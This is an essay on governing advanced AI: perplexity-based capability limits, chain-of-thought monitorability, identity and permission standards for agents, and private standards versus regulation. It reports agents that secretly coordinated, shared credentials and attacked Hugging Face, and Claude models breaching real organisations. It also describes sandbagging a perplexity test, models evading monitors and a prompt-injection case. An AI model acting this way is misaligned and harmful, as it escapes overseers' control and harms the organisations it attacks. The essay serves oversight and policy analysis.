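On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Manheim objected that the scores depend on a model's *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "unsafe" as a single token, and another might split it into "un" and "safe".

Suppose two models both give "unsafe" a 40% chance of coming next. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The second splits the word into two tokens, giving "un" a probability of 50% and then "safe" a probability of 80%. These multiply to 40%, so the two losses still add up to 0.92. The second model's average loss per token is therefore only 0.46, even though it predicts the word no better than the first.

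The effect remains over a longer text. Take two models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040:

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Characters in the passage | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,300 | 0.80 | 5,200 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 1,600 | 0.65 | 5,200 | 0.20 |

If the limit were 0.70, model B would have crossed it and model A could continue, even though they predict equally well. Manheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple comparison of published scores would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any limit, which would favor the company that proposed the measure.

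Dividing the loss by the number of characters removes the difference, because the passage has the same 5,200 characters whichever model processes it. Suleyman suggested a version of this, *bits per byte*, which expresses the loss in the units computers use to store text. For ordinary English letters, which take one byte each, both models would score 0.20 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per byte.

Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The calculation is easy, but Manheim still objected that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair. The adjustment may also matter for comparing OpenAI's own models, because its tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A concern reported by thezvi is that the published graph does not correct for this change.

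### What a common unit leaves unsolved

Even in bits per byte, the result depends on the test text. OpenAI's test text is private and consists of its own code. A developer that trains on a lot of similar code will score better than an equally capable developer that concentrates on other material. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to what OpenAI's older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, could do. A neutral institute could instead assemble a mixed collection of new text and code and keep it secret.

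Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. Suppose one model's first guess is right for nine tokens out of ten, with 99% confidence each time, but it gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.01%. Its log-perplexity is 0.93. A more hesitant model is right for eight tokens out of ten, with 60% confidence each time, and gives the correct token a probability of 30% in the other two cases. Its log-perplexity is 0.65, which is lower and therefore better, although it is wrong twice as often. Base models rarely differ this oddly over millions of tokens, so the problem matters less for setting a limit than for choosing between two products, but it is a reason not to treat small differences in perplexity as differences in ability.

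A more serious gap is that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. A model can solve far harder problems when it works through them in writing before answering, yet the log-perplexity of its base model stays the same. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Someone relying on perplexity alone would have concluded that the company was hardly advancing. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, but a company that reached a perplexity limit would have a strong reason to put its effort back into reasoning. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposals are therefore essential, but OpenAI has not said which ones it means.

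The scale also has an unknown lower end. Every text is partly unpredictable, such as in the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test is 0.5, a model that goes from 0.80 to 0.70 has made a third of the possible improvement. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, it has made half. Pachocki expects that close to this floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

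Finally, outsiders cannot verify the scores because OpenAI calculated them on code that only it and its partners can see. Thezvi also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. Anyone with access could settle such doubts quickly, but very few people have it.

A binding limit would make verification harder, because a developer that wanted to continue would need its model to look worse, not better as on an ordinary benchmark. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing useful abilities. A developer could add a step that takes 5% off every probability and spreads it over nonsense tokens, then remove the step after the test. Each loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so a model with a loss of 0.69 would score 0.74. Manheim thinks perplexity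 is still harder to game than most measures, except through deliberate sabotage of this kind. An inspector would have a fair chance of catching such sabotage if they could run the model and examine the training records, but not if they received only the reported number.

Perplexity is still useful despite these faults. It has remained informative since GPT-2, whereas models can exhaust tests such as FrontierMath within a year or so. It works best for tracking one developer's models over time on an unchanged test, which is how OpenAI has used it. To serve as a legal or contractual limit across companies, it would need a neutral test set, a common unit, an inspector and at least one further measure of what the finished system can do.

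### Monitorability as the condition for going on

The proposal would also require developers to meet conditions before they cross a limit. Altman and Brockman want the condition for the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, which is how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions.

The main way to monitor a model today is to read its *chain of thought*, the steps it writes down while working on a problem. If an invoice agent writes that it will hide a failed payment, another program can flag the sentence and stop the agent. Altman and Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. According to *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*, from the Bulgarian outlet Dir.bg, Brockman explained at a conference that advanced systems can do more of their work without writing it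 out in detail. Pachocki expects the present methods of checking alignment to get worse still between 0.7 and 0.68, and models to recognise tests and training more often.

These admissions are more credible because they go against OpenAI's commercial interest. They also make monitorability a sensible condition, since safeguards such as stopping an agent or withdrawing a model depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. If monitorability declines while capability grows, each new model will be both more dangerous and harder to monitor, and a limit on capability alone would only postpone that problem.

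Pachocki gives only one example of a milestone, the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This would be too loose as a requirement in a standard, because a developer could call almost any new monitor a successor. A usable milestone would have to specify how much misbehaviour the monitor must catch, in which tasks, and how many false alarms it may raise.

A monitor's catch rate and its false alarm rate both matter. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 90 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and the people checking them would probably soon stop looking carefully. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half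 of all alarms would be real. Both versions of the monitor would meet a standard that required only a 90% catch rate.

An assessor could estimate the detection rate by giving agents tasks with a known opportunity or instruction to misbehave, and counting how often the monitor detected the misbehaviour. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the assessor had thought of, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently in real work. The standard would also have to prohibit using the milestone's monitor in training, so that models do not learn to hide misbehaviour from it.

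Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, reaching the first limit could lead to a long halt. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In practice, a halt without an end date would put great pressure on developers to settle for a weaker milestone, and according to the essay, interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The agreement would be more likely to hold if the developers fixed the required detection rate before any of them reached the limit, when none would know whose model would fail.

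The milestone is also hard to verify before anyone crosses the limit. It is supposed to show that people could monitor a model beyond that point, but they can test the monitor only on models that have not reached it. Altman and Brockman's successive thresholds partly solve this if they are close together. If a monitor worked at 0.74, training could continue to 0.73, where assessors would test the monitor again, so each decision would rest on a short extrapolation. The steps would have to become smaller as scores approached the unknown floor.

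## Can standards for identity, permissions and logging hold autonomous agents?

A limit on new base models would not restrain an agent running on an existing one. Such an agent writes its own notes and programs, so nobody can specify in advance everything it will do. A standard can instead specify the conditions under which it acts: how it proves its identity, what it has permission to use, what records others keep of its actions and how people can stop it. An office keycard works similarly. It opens only certain doors, leaves a record at each one and stops working when a guard cancels it, whether or not the visitor is honest.

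This approach suits self-adapting systems because the limits can stay the same while the agent changes. For example, an agent that teaches itself a new skill still needs permission to spend money. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities. Everett Smith, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded a company that develops tools for overseeing agents and could benefit if others act on that ranking.

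### One booking, step by step

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for no more than 400 euros. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on agents like this, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It lists standards that could apply, and NIST named several newer ones in a later blog post, *Back to the Future*.

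| Step | What has to happen | Standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent gets a name and a cryptographic key of its own | SPIFFE for the key, SCIM to create and cancel the account |
| Delegation | The employee lends the agent a small part of her authority | OpenID Connect to confirm who she is, OAuth 2.0 for the permission, Rich Authorization Requests for its exact limits |
| Tool call | The agent finds a booking tool and uses it | Model Context Protocol (MCP), which relies on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |
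| Access decision | A separate program allows or refuses the purchase | AuthZEN for the question and answer, NGAC for the policy |
| Handing on | A second agent books the hotel with narrower authority | Transaction Tokens, still in development |
| Approval | The employee confirms an unusual purchase | No standard |
| Log | The company records which agent did what, and for whom | General guidance on logs, not yet adapted to agents |
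| Stop | The company cancels the agent's access | SCIM and short-lived permissions, but nothing that cancels the flight |

Many people skip the identity step and give the agent their own password. The airline's records then show that the employee bought the ticket herself, so if the agent buys the wrong one, nobody can prove who made the mistake. If the agent has its own key, the records list it under its own name, linked to hers.

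OAuth lets the employee delegate the task without sharing her password. The agent receives a *token*, a digital pass that the booking service accepts. Older tokens grant broad permissions, such as use of the whole travel account. Rich Authorization Requests can limit the permission to, for example, one return flight to Lisbon for up to 400 euros. If the agent then tries to buy a 900-euro ticket, the service can refuse, whatever the agent's reasoning. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a key that the agent holds.

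MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to discover and use tools. The tool call is also a good place for the company to apply its own rules. For example, a program separate from the agent can check each purchase against the travel policy and refuse a first-class ticket. If the agent passes the hotel booking to another agent, Transaction Tokens would carry the original permission along but narrow it, so the second agent could pay for two nights but not buy flights.

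Human approval is harder to standardise. If an agent asks an employee for permission 300 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, she spends 50 minutes clicking "allow" and will probably stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one. Some AI companies are working on ways to have a person approve an agent's plan once, before it starts. MCP's specification warns against using its requests for human input to collect sensitive information, because an agent that obtains a password this way could pose as the user.

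Logs have a similar gap. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof records of both their actions and their intentions. Actions are easier to record this way, because the airline and the policy program can each keep a log that the agent cannot alter. A record of intentions depends largely on the agent's own account, so its reliability is limited by how monitorable the model is.

Even if every step works, the agent can still do the job badly. It might choose a 390-euro flight that lands after the employee's meeting, which is within its permissions but useless to her. A reader commenting on NIST's post raised a related problem with longer tasks. An agent may change tools, hand work to other agents and find new routes to its goal. Even if each step is authorised, the overall result may no longer match what the person asked for.

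The agent may also outgrow its permissions. If the company replaces the model behind its travel agent with a much more capable one, the agent keeps its name, key and access. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A standard could require permissions to lapse whenever the model or the tools change, so that somebody has to decide again what the agent may do. This would work less well for an agent that rewrites its notes every night. The company could make that agent's permissions expire each week, but automatic renewal would add nothing unless the agent had to pass a test first.

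### Agents on the open web

All this is easier inside one company, which can register its agents and control the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the project's first phase. An airline that sells to the public has to deal with such agents, and may not be able to tell them from people if customers have shared their passwords. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

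The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also maintains OAuth, has two groups working on how AI systems deal with websites. Flanagan (2026) compares them in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*. The AI Preferences group is writing a standard that lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, for instance that nobody may train a model on it. The standard will not enforce those preferences, identify the crawlers that collect the content or determine whether an AI system respected them. The Web Bot Auth group is developing a cryptographic method for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

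Suppose a newspaper's site asks AI developers not to train on its articles. With only a standard for stating that request, honest developers would comply, but others could ignore it without anyone noticing. If the site could also require automated visitors to identify themselves, it could turn away those that refused. It still couldn't check what identified visitors did with the articles.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the standards for web pages, has had a community group since 2025 that works on protocols for AI agents to find and identify each other and cooperate. Anyone can join, and the group's reports are not W3C standards. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now under the Linux Foundation, has much the same purpose. Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect, but lists ISO, IEEE,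 the OpenID Foundation and several others working on different parts of the subject. A developer still has to work out which of their documents to follow.

### Do companies have their own reason to adopt them?

Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand in 2025 for standards that connect AI systems, but agents have changed this. If agents from 20 companies must each connect to 100 services, separate connections would require 2,000 pieces of software. A common protocol cuts this to 120, one for each company and service, and companies that don't adopt it lose customers.

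This change favours standards, but mainly the parts of them that make connections work. A travel-booking agent with unlimited access to a company's accounts books flights just as well as one with a narrow permission, and takes less time to set up. NIST observes that a broad key with no early expiry date is often the fastest way to get an agent running. A company that takes this shortcut benefits at once, while its customers and the services its agent visits bear part of the risk.

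The two kinds of standard are partly linked. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, so a company that adopts MCP to connect also gets a tool for limiting access, though it can still set the limits far too wide. Airlines and banks have a stronger reason to insist on narrow permissions, because they may bear the cost of a disputed purchase, and they can refuse agents that don't meet their conditions. They would exert the kind of pressure that Roberts and Ziosi thought AI's customers were too scattered to apply, at least while agents depended on them more than the reverse. They have less bargaining power over an agent that can click through an ordinary website like a person.

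### What has NIST's initiative produced?

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST warned that innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" without trust in agents and common ways to connect them. The initiative supports standards that industry writes, protocols that open-source communities maintain, and research into agents' security and identity. The National Science Foundation also invests in the security of open-source agent protocols, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

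NIST began by asking for advice and received more than 600 responses to its concept paper. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain OpenID Connect, replied that the infrastructure for managing identity and access was "still maturing". It was concerned about the gap between what people expect of that infrastructure and what companies have installed.

NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should step in when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a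 log the agent cannot alter.

The same article explains why these principles have to work together. In a "confused deputy" attack, an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that the outsider lacks. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the travel agent to send the employee's passport details to a stranger. A unique identity for the agent would not prevent this, because the agent is the one sending the details. A narrow permission that doesn't cover passport data would help, and so would a separate program that applies the same fixed rule every time.

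NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to address this with a practice guide containing working examples built in its laboratories. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project potential and asked for comments. NIST's plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI is also at an early stage. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed subjects, but the only draft it offers covers predictive AI. "Super intelligence" in these titles means any AI, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term.

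Within ten months, NIST had published principles and advice but no finished standard for agents. That is quick compared with ISO, and NIST never planned to write the protocols itself. Most of the standards used in the Lisbon booking existed before the initiative began, so companies could limit their agents' access without waiting for it.

### Which of the 2026 failures did existing rules forbid?

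According to METR's investigation, cited by Biometric Update, OpenAI had intended the roughly 1,200 agents in its July evaluation to work in isolation, but they set up an unauthorised channel and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found working credentials, shared them and got into systems outside the evaluation.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in ten of the runs (about 8%). The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower, since it depends heavily on the task.

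Some of what went wrong was already contrary to ordinary security practice.

| Failure | What existing standards already required | What they had not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found working credentials | Protect credentials and limit what each one opens | Hundreds of copies that share a discovery |
| Security tests reached real organisations | Keep test systems apart from live ones | A program under test that can break into an organisation by itself |
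| Isolated agents communicated | Restrict which systems can exchange data | Programs that organise a joint effort nobody asked for |
| Agents knew an action was out of bounds and continued | Record actions, and hold the user to account | An offender whom the threat of punishment may not deter |

Security standards cover dishonest insiders, but they were written for human ones. An employee who knows that her actions are logged may refrain from misconduct for fear of losing her job. There is little reason to assume that an agent will, so its log is mostly useful for stopping it and for establishing what its operator should have done.

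Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued advice on such failures, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. The travel agent would cause a control incident if it got around the 400-euro limit without being told to. If hidden text on a web page had told it to do so, the agencies would class the event as an attack, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

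The definition also includes "implicit" policies, which makes it harder to apply, because an auditor can check a written limit far more easily than an unwritten expectation. If the agent claimed a student discount for an employee who isn't a student, most people would say it had broken a rule, but the company may never have written that rule down.

Nine of the ten technical measures the agencies list refer to earlier security guidance, which is good evidence of how much was already known. These include the measures on giving agents only the access they need and restricting their network connections. The exception is a recommendation to tell agents clearly what their task covers and which limits apply. The references do not prove that the earlier guidance would have prevented the incidents. For instance, the advice to stop agents from coordinating is based on a general control on protecting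 networks, and the control's original readers probably did not infer that advice from it.

Telling agents the limits is useful but would not have been enough at Hugging Face, where agents knew that the attack was unintended. Limits also have to work when agents ignore them, which depends heavily on correct configuration. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If a company gets 999 of 1,000 access settings right, its staff may never come across the faulty one, but an agent that keeps trying other routes to its goal is much more likely to find it.

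Under the practices, developers should also respond to a failure by collecting evidence, shutting down the activity, checking the containment before agents resume work, and informing the affected parties and the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that leaders should be satisfied with a risk assessment before a training run or evaluation starts. All of this is voluntary and applies mainly to developers training and evaluating agents, although companies that use agents may follow it too.

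In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the practices don't tell developers to monitor identities and access tokens. This would be a serious omission, because an agent with a valid token can look like an ordinary user to the organisation it has entered. Parnes is an executive at a security company, so he has a commercial interest in more monitoring. The practices do refer to a separate report on protecting tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but a developer could easily overlook advice that appears only in a reference.

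NIST plans to revise its main guide to security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The split makes sense because a system can be secure against intruders and still do harm. NIST may also update its guidance on logs.

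### Rules enforced at machine speed

The road map grew out of a workshop where participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. Some engineers therefore want AI systems to enforce the rules themselves. Rahul Chandel, who has built financial and messaging systems, argues for this in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, each with its own legal requirements. Every new algorithm led to weeks of legal review, and European requirements once halted the whole operation for several weeks.

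Chandel proposes "autonomic governance", in which the system contains the rules and applies them as it runs. It would interpret changing policies without human help, adjust its approach as risks change, and detect and correct its own violations. He says such systems have already processed billions in value more reliably than manual reviews did, but gives no figures to check the comparison against. He also wants a log of every decision, emergency stops and a route to human review.

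A reader objected in the comments that governance requires separating those who make the rules from those who must obey them, and compared the proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws in real time. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and the AI would only carry them out. He had in mind routine matters such as monitoring transactions, and said the system should stop and call a person in any high-stakes case.

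He answers much of the objection, but he also gives up part of the original proposal. A program that applies a fixed spending limit no more governs itself than a lift that refuses to move when overloaded, but a system that *interprets* changing policies has more freedom. Suppose a travel policy allows employees to fly business class "when necessary". If the agent decides what is necessary, it can approve its own bookings by reading the phrase generously, and it may do so thousands of times before anyone checks.

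Solving the speed problem doesn't require giving the agent that freedom. The policy program in the Lisbon booking works as fast as the agent, and the agent cannot edit it. The American agencies similarly recommend that, for emergencies, developers decide in advance how to respond to particular events and have software carry out the response automatically. People would still make the rules, but before the agent started work.

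Fixed rules cannot catch everything, so companies also use AI models to watch other models. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches is only partly independent, since they may share blind spots. The Hugging Face attack is another reason for caution, because agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated. A standard could require a monitor from a different developer, or at least regular tests of the monitor on known violations. It should also bar agents from changing the instructions of the monitor that watches them.

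The difficult cases are controls that have to adapt. Chandel's fraud system adjusts its own threshold for suspicious payments, which is useful when criminals change their methods. A standard could let such a system tighten the threshold by itself but require a person to approve any loosening. Tightening also does harm because it blocks more payments from honest customers, so the standard would have to limit how far the system may tighten without approval.

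## Why might standards remain the main practical lever?

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, University of Pennsylvania legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach to governing AI, because they think no ideal approach is available. They accept that private standards are voluntary and that companies may dominate the drafting. But they compare standards with what governments could realistically use instead, whereas sceptics usually compare them with what self-adapting AI would need.

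### The second-best argument

Mueller and Yoo begin with what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy, rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one. The qualities people want from AI rules conflict. Public consultation takes time, so a more democratic process is usually slower. Detailed requirements give developers clear guidance but go out of date sooner. The people with the most technical knowledge often have a stake in the outcome. A regulator faces the same conflicts as a standards committee, so a fault in standards is a reason to reject them only if the alternative does better.

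They also argue that somebody will write detailed requirements for AI whatever governments decide. Even a court that judges whether a developer was careless ends up stating what a careful developer would have done. That leaves the question of who should write the requirements.

Mueller and Yoo prefer private bodies for several reasons. Companies can try competing standards and drop one that works badly, but they have to follow a bad regulation until the regulator changes it. Private bodies can draw on experts whom governments struggle to hire, since industry salaries for new PhDs in AI can reach $800,000. Private bodies can also start work without a statute. And companies can follow one standard in many countries, whereas a law normally applies only in the country that passed it.

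Mueller and Yoo's claim that private bodies move faster is the weakest part of the case. ISO now gives a committee up to 36 months to get a project approved, and they concede that standards bodies often recreate the slow procedures of government to keep their legitimacy.

Mueller and Yoo's case against performance-based regulation also counts against their own proposal. Under such regulation, a government sets a result, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, and leaves the method to the company. Mueller and Yoo think AI's risks are often hard to measure so simply. But a private committee that wanted to set a limit would have to measure the same risks. If it couldn't, it would describe procedures instead, and companies could then earn certificates without showing much about how their AI behaves.

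Large companies' influence is a serious objection to private standards, but it applies to public rules too. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They also point out that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers often want different things.

Mueller and Yoo's most useful remedy is to make consensus require agreement within each stakeholder group. Without that rule, if civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object to a text, the committee can still find that it has consensus. The rule would also give each stakeholder group something close to a veto, so a committee that adopted it would probably work more slowly. Mueller and Yoo also criticize ISO and the IEC because independent experts can't join directly and the finished standards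 cost money to read.

### What do the historical cases show?

Mueller and Yoo support their argument with examples from computing. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let police read encrypted messages. A researcher found serious flaws, few people adopted it, and the government soon gave up. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect home devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had a longer range and higher speeds and won that market. Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers became frustrated with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force and left to form the World Wide Web Consortium.

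These cases show that private groups can write good technical standards and that competition can give users alternatives to bad ones, but not that companies will accept restraints. A laptop maker that adopted Wi-Fi got a better laptop, but a developer that delays a model for safety tests loses time to its rivals while other people get much of the benefit. Roberts and Ziosi had this difference in mind when they called the internet a poor guide to AI safety.

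Competition also works less well when buyers can't judge the product. Most buyers notice a slow wireless connection, but hardly any can tell which of two safety standards prevents more accidents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, by Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), refers to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. They report that companies are unsure which rules to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance.

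The history of network standards is even harder to apply to recursive self-improvement. In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, planned a complete architecture for computer networks in advance. ISO lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which judged proposals by whether working versions already existed. Mueller and Yoo conclude that a standard written too early may give only an illusion of safety. But if developers waited for working examples of fully autonomous AI research before agreeing on controls, the process they wanted to control would already be running. A committee could partly avoid this by standardising precautions that a few developers have already tried.

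Mueller and Yoo's main example of law falling behind is the compute threshold, which triggers legal duties when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set it at 10^26. A few months after the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with far less computing, though some analysts dispute how little it used. A private standard with the same threshold would have been just as wrong, although its drafters might have corrected it sooner.

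### Why adopt a standard that costs money?

Cihon distinguishes *network standards*, which companies follow because others do, from *enforced standards*, which need outside pressure. He shows that enforced standards can spread widely. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certifying one site could cost over $100,000. Companies paid largely because a certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators.

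This is good evidence that companies sometimes adopt costly voluntary standards. But ISO 14001 is a management-system standard, so it doesn't limit what a factory may emit. Cihon acknowledges that it has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects similarly limited results for AI. He also warns that standards for basic research, where self-improvement would take place, have no precedent.

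In Cihon's best example of how restraint spreads, a US law restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the manufacturer DuPont then lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits. A company that already bears the cost of a rule has a reason to want its competitors to bear it too.

Steam boilers had a similar history inside the United States. From 1866 an insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, inspected the boilers it covered, but owners could go without insurance. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced legal rules for boilers in 1907 and Ohio did in 1911, so manufacturers that sold in several states had to satisfy different requirements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915, and states and cities wrote it into their laws. Explosions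 became much rarer over the following decades, though better steel and welding also contributed.

For boilers, the law created the demand for a standard, and the standard then saved each state from writing its own. American states are now passing separate AI laws, which could create the same demand. But AI inspectors have no settled quantities to measure, such as the pressure and steel plate thickness that boiler inspectors could check.

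A government can also create demand through what it buys. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It became a practical requirement for many suppliers after an American executive order and later purchasing rules called for it. But purchasing rules can be patchy. Cihon found that individual managers in the US Defense Department could decide whether to put a given engineering standard into a contract. Purchasing rules also affect only companies that want the government's business.

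Mueller and Yoo rely on a milder form of pressure, the threat of a law. If standards are too weak or companies ignore them, the government can step in, so companies have a reason to adopt strict standards themselves. But companies may do just enough to make a law look unnecessary, and they will have less reason to comply once the threat fades.

The threat has grown since the American elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and that many of them promise to investigate technology companies. But President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and the Democrats would need Republican votes for the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

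### What would the alternatives have to measure?

Mueller and Yoo compare private standards mainly with traditional regulation and say little about whether other tools could work without standards. Each of those tools requires someone to answer a question about an AI system or its developer.

| Tool | The question | Can anyone answer it without a detailed standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Is this system safe enough to release? | Only by using wide discretion |
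| Liability | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Yes, but usually after the harm |
| Audit law | Did the developer do what it should? | Only by checking the developer against its own promises |
| Insurance | How likely are claims, and how large? | Yes, where there are long records of similar losses |
| International agreement | Is the other side complying? | Only for very simple limits |
| Ban or cap | Has anyone crossed the line? | Often, if the line is crude |

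Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, published in October. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and a new federal authority would license smaller ones. Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility.

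The people running those facilities would need tests and pass marks. They could write their own, but then the government would be doing a standards body's work. Executives would also have to sign quarterly safety statements under penalty of perjury. This duty too would work better with a precise standard, because a prosecutor could prove much more easily that an executive lied about a test result than that they lied by calling a system "safe". Licensing adds a power that standards committees lack, since an authority can reject a system because the evidence is poor, even when the developer disagrees.

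Liability lawsuits need the least preparation. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, a court can hear experts and decide whether the agent's developer was careless, even if no standard exists. Following a standard can help the developer's defence but doesn't settle the case.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have gone further by letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers could have used the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to seek certification. But if the standard was weak, people could have been left both poorly protected from injury and unable to claim damages. Letting courts treat compliance as evidence is safer, because developers then still have a reason to deal with known dangers that the standard misses.

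Liability is a poor tool for the worst risks. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. If AI systems are improving their successors inside a laboratory, there may be nobody to sue until it's too late.

A 2021 New York City law forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's rules specify how auditors must compare results for different groups but do not set a ratio at which a tool fails. An employer can therefore publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

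Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, they can't catch a plan that is too weak. AI could also change a lot between audits. If the length of tasks it can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. Auditors would do better to examine how the developer approves changes during the year than to concentrate on the model in use at the time of the audit.

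California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. This would help companies find an auditor, but they could still choose the one with the most lenient method unless all auditors had to use the same criteria.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws. If state audit laws survive, a common standard would let one set of audit records serve several of them, as the boiler code did for manufacturers.

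**Insurance.** Trout and colleagues want insurers to use standards to judge risk and decide whom to cover. Insurers did similar work in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

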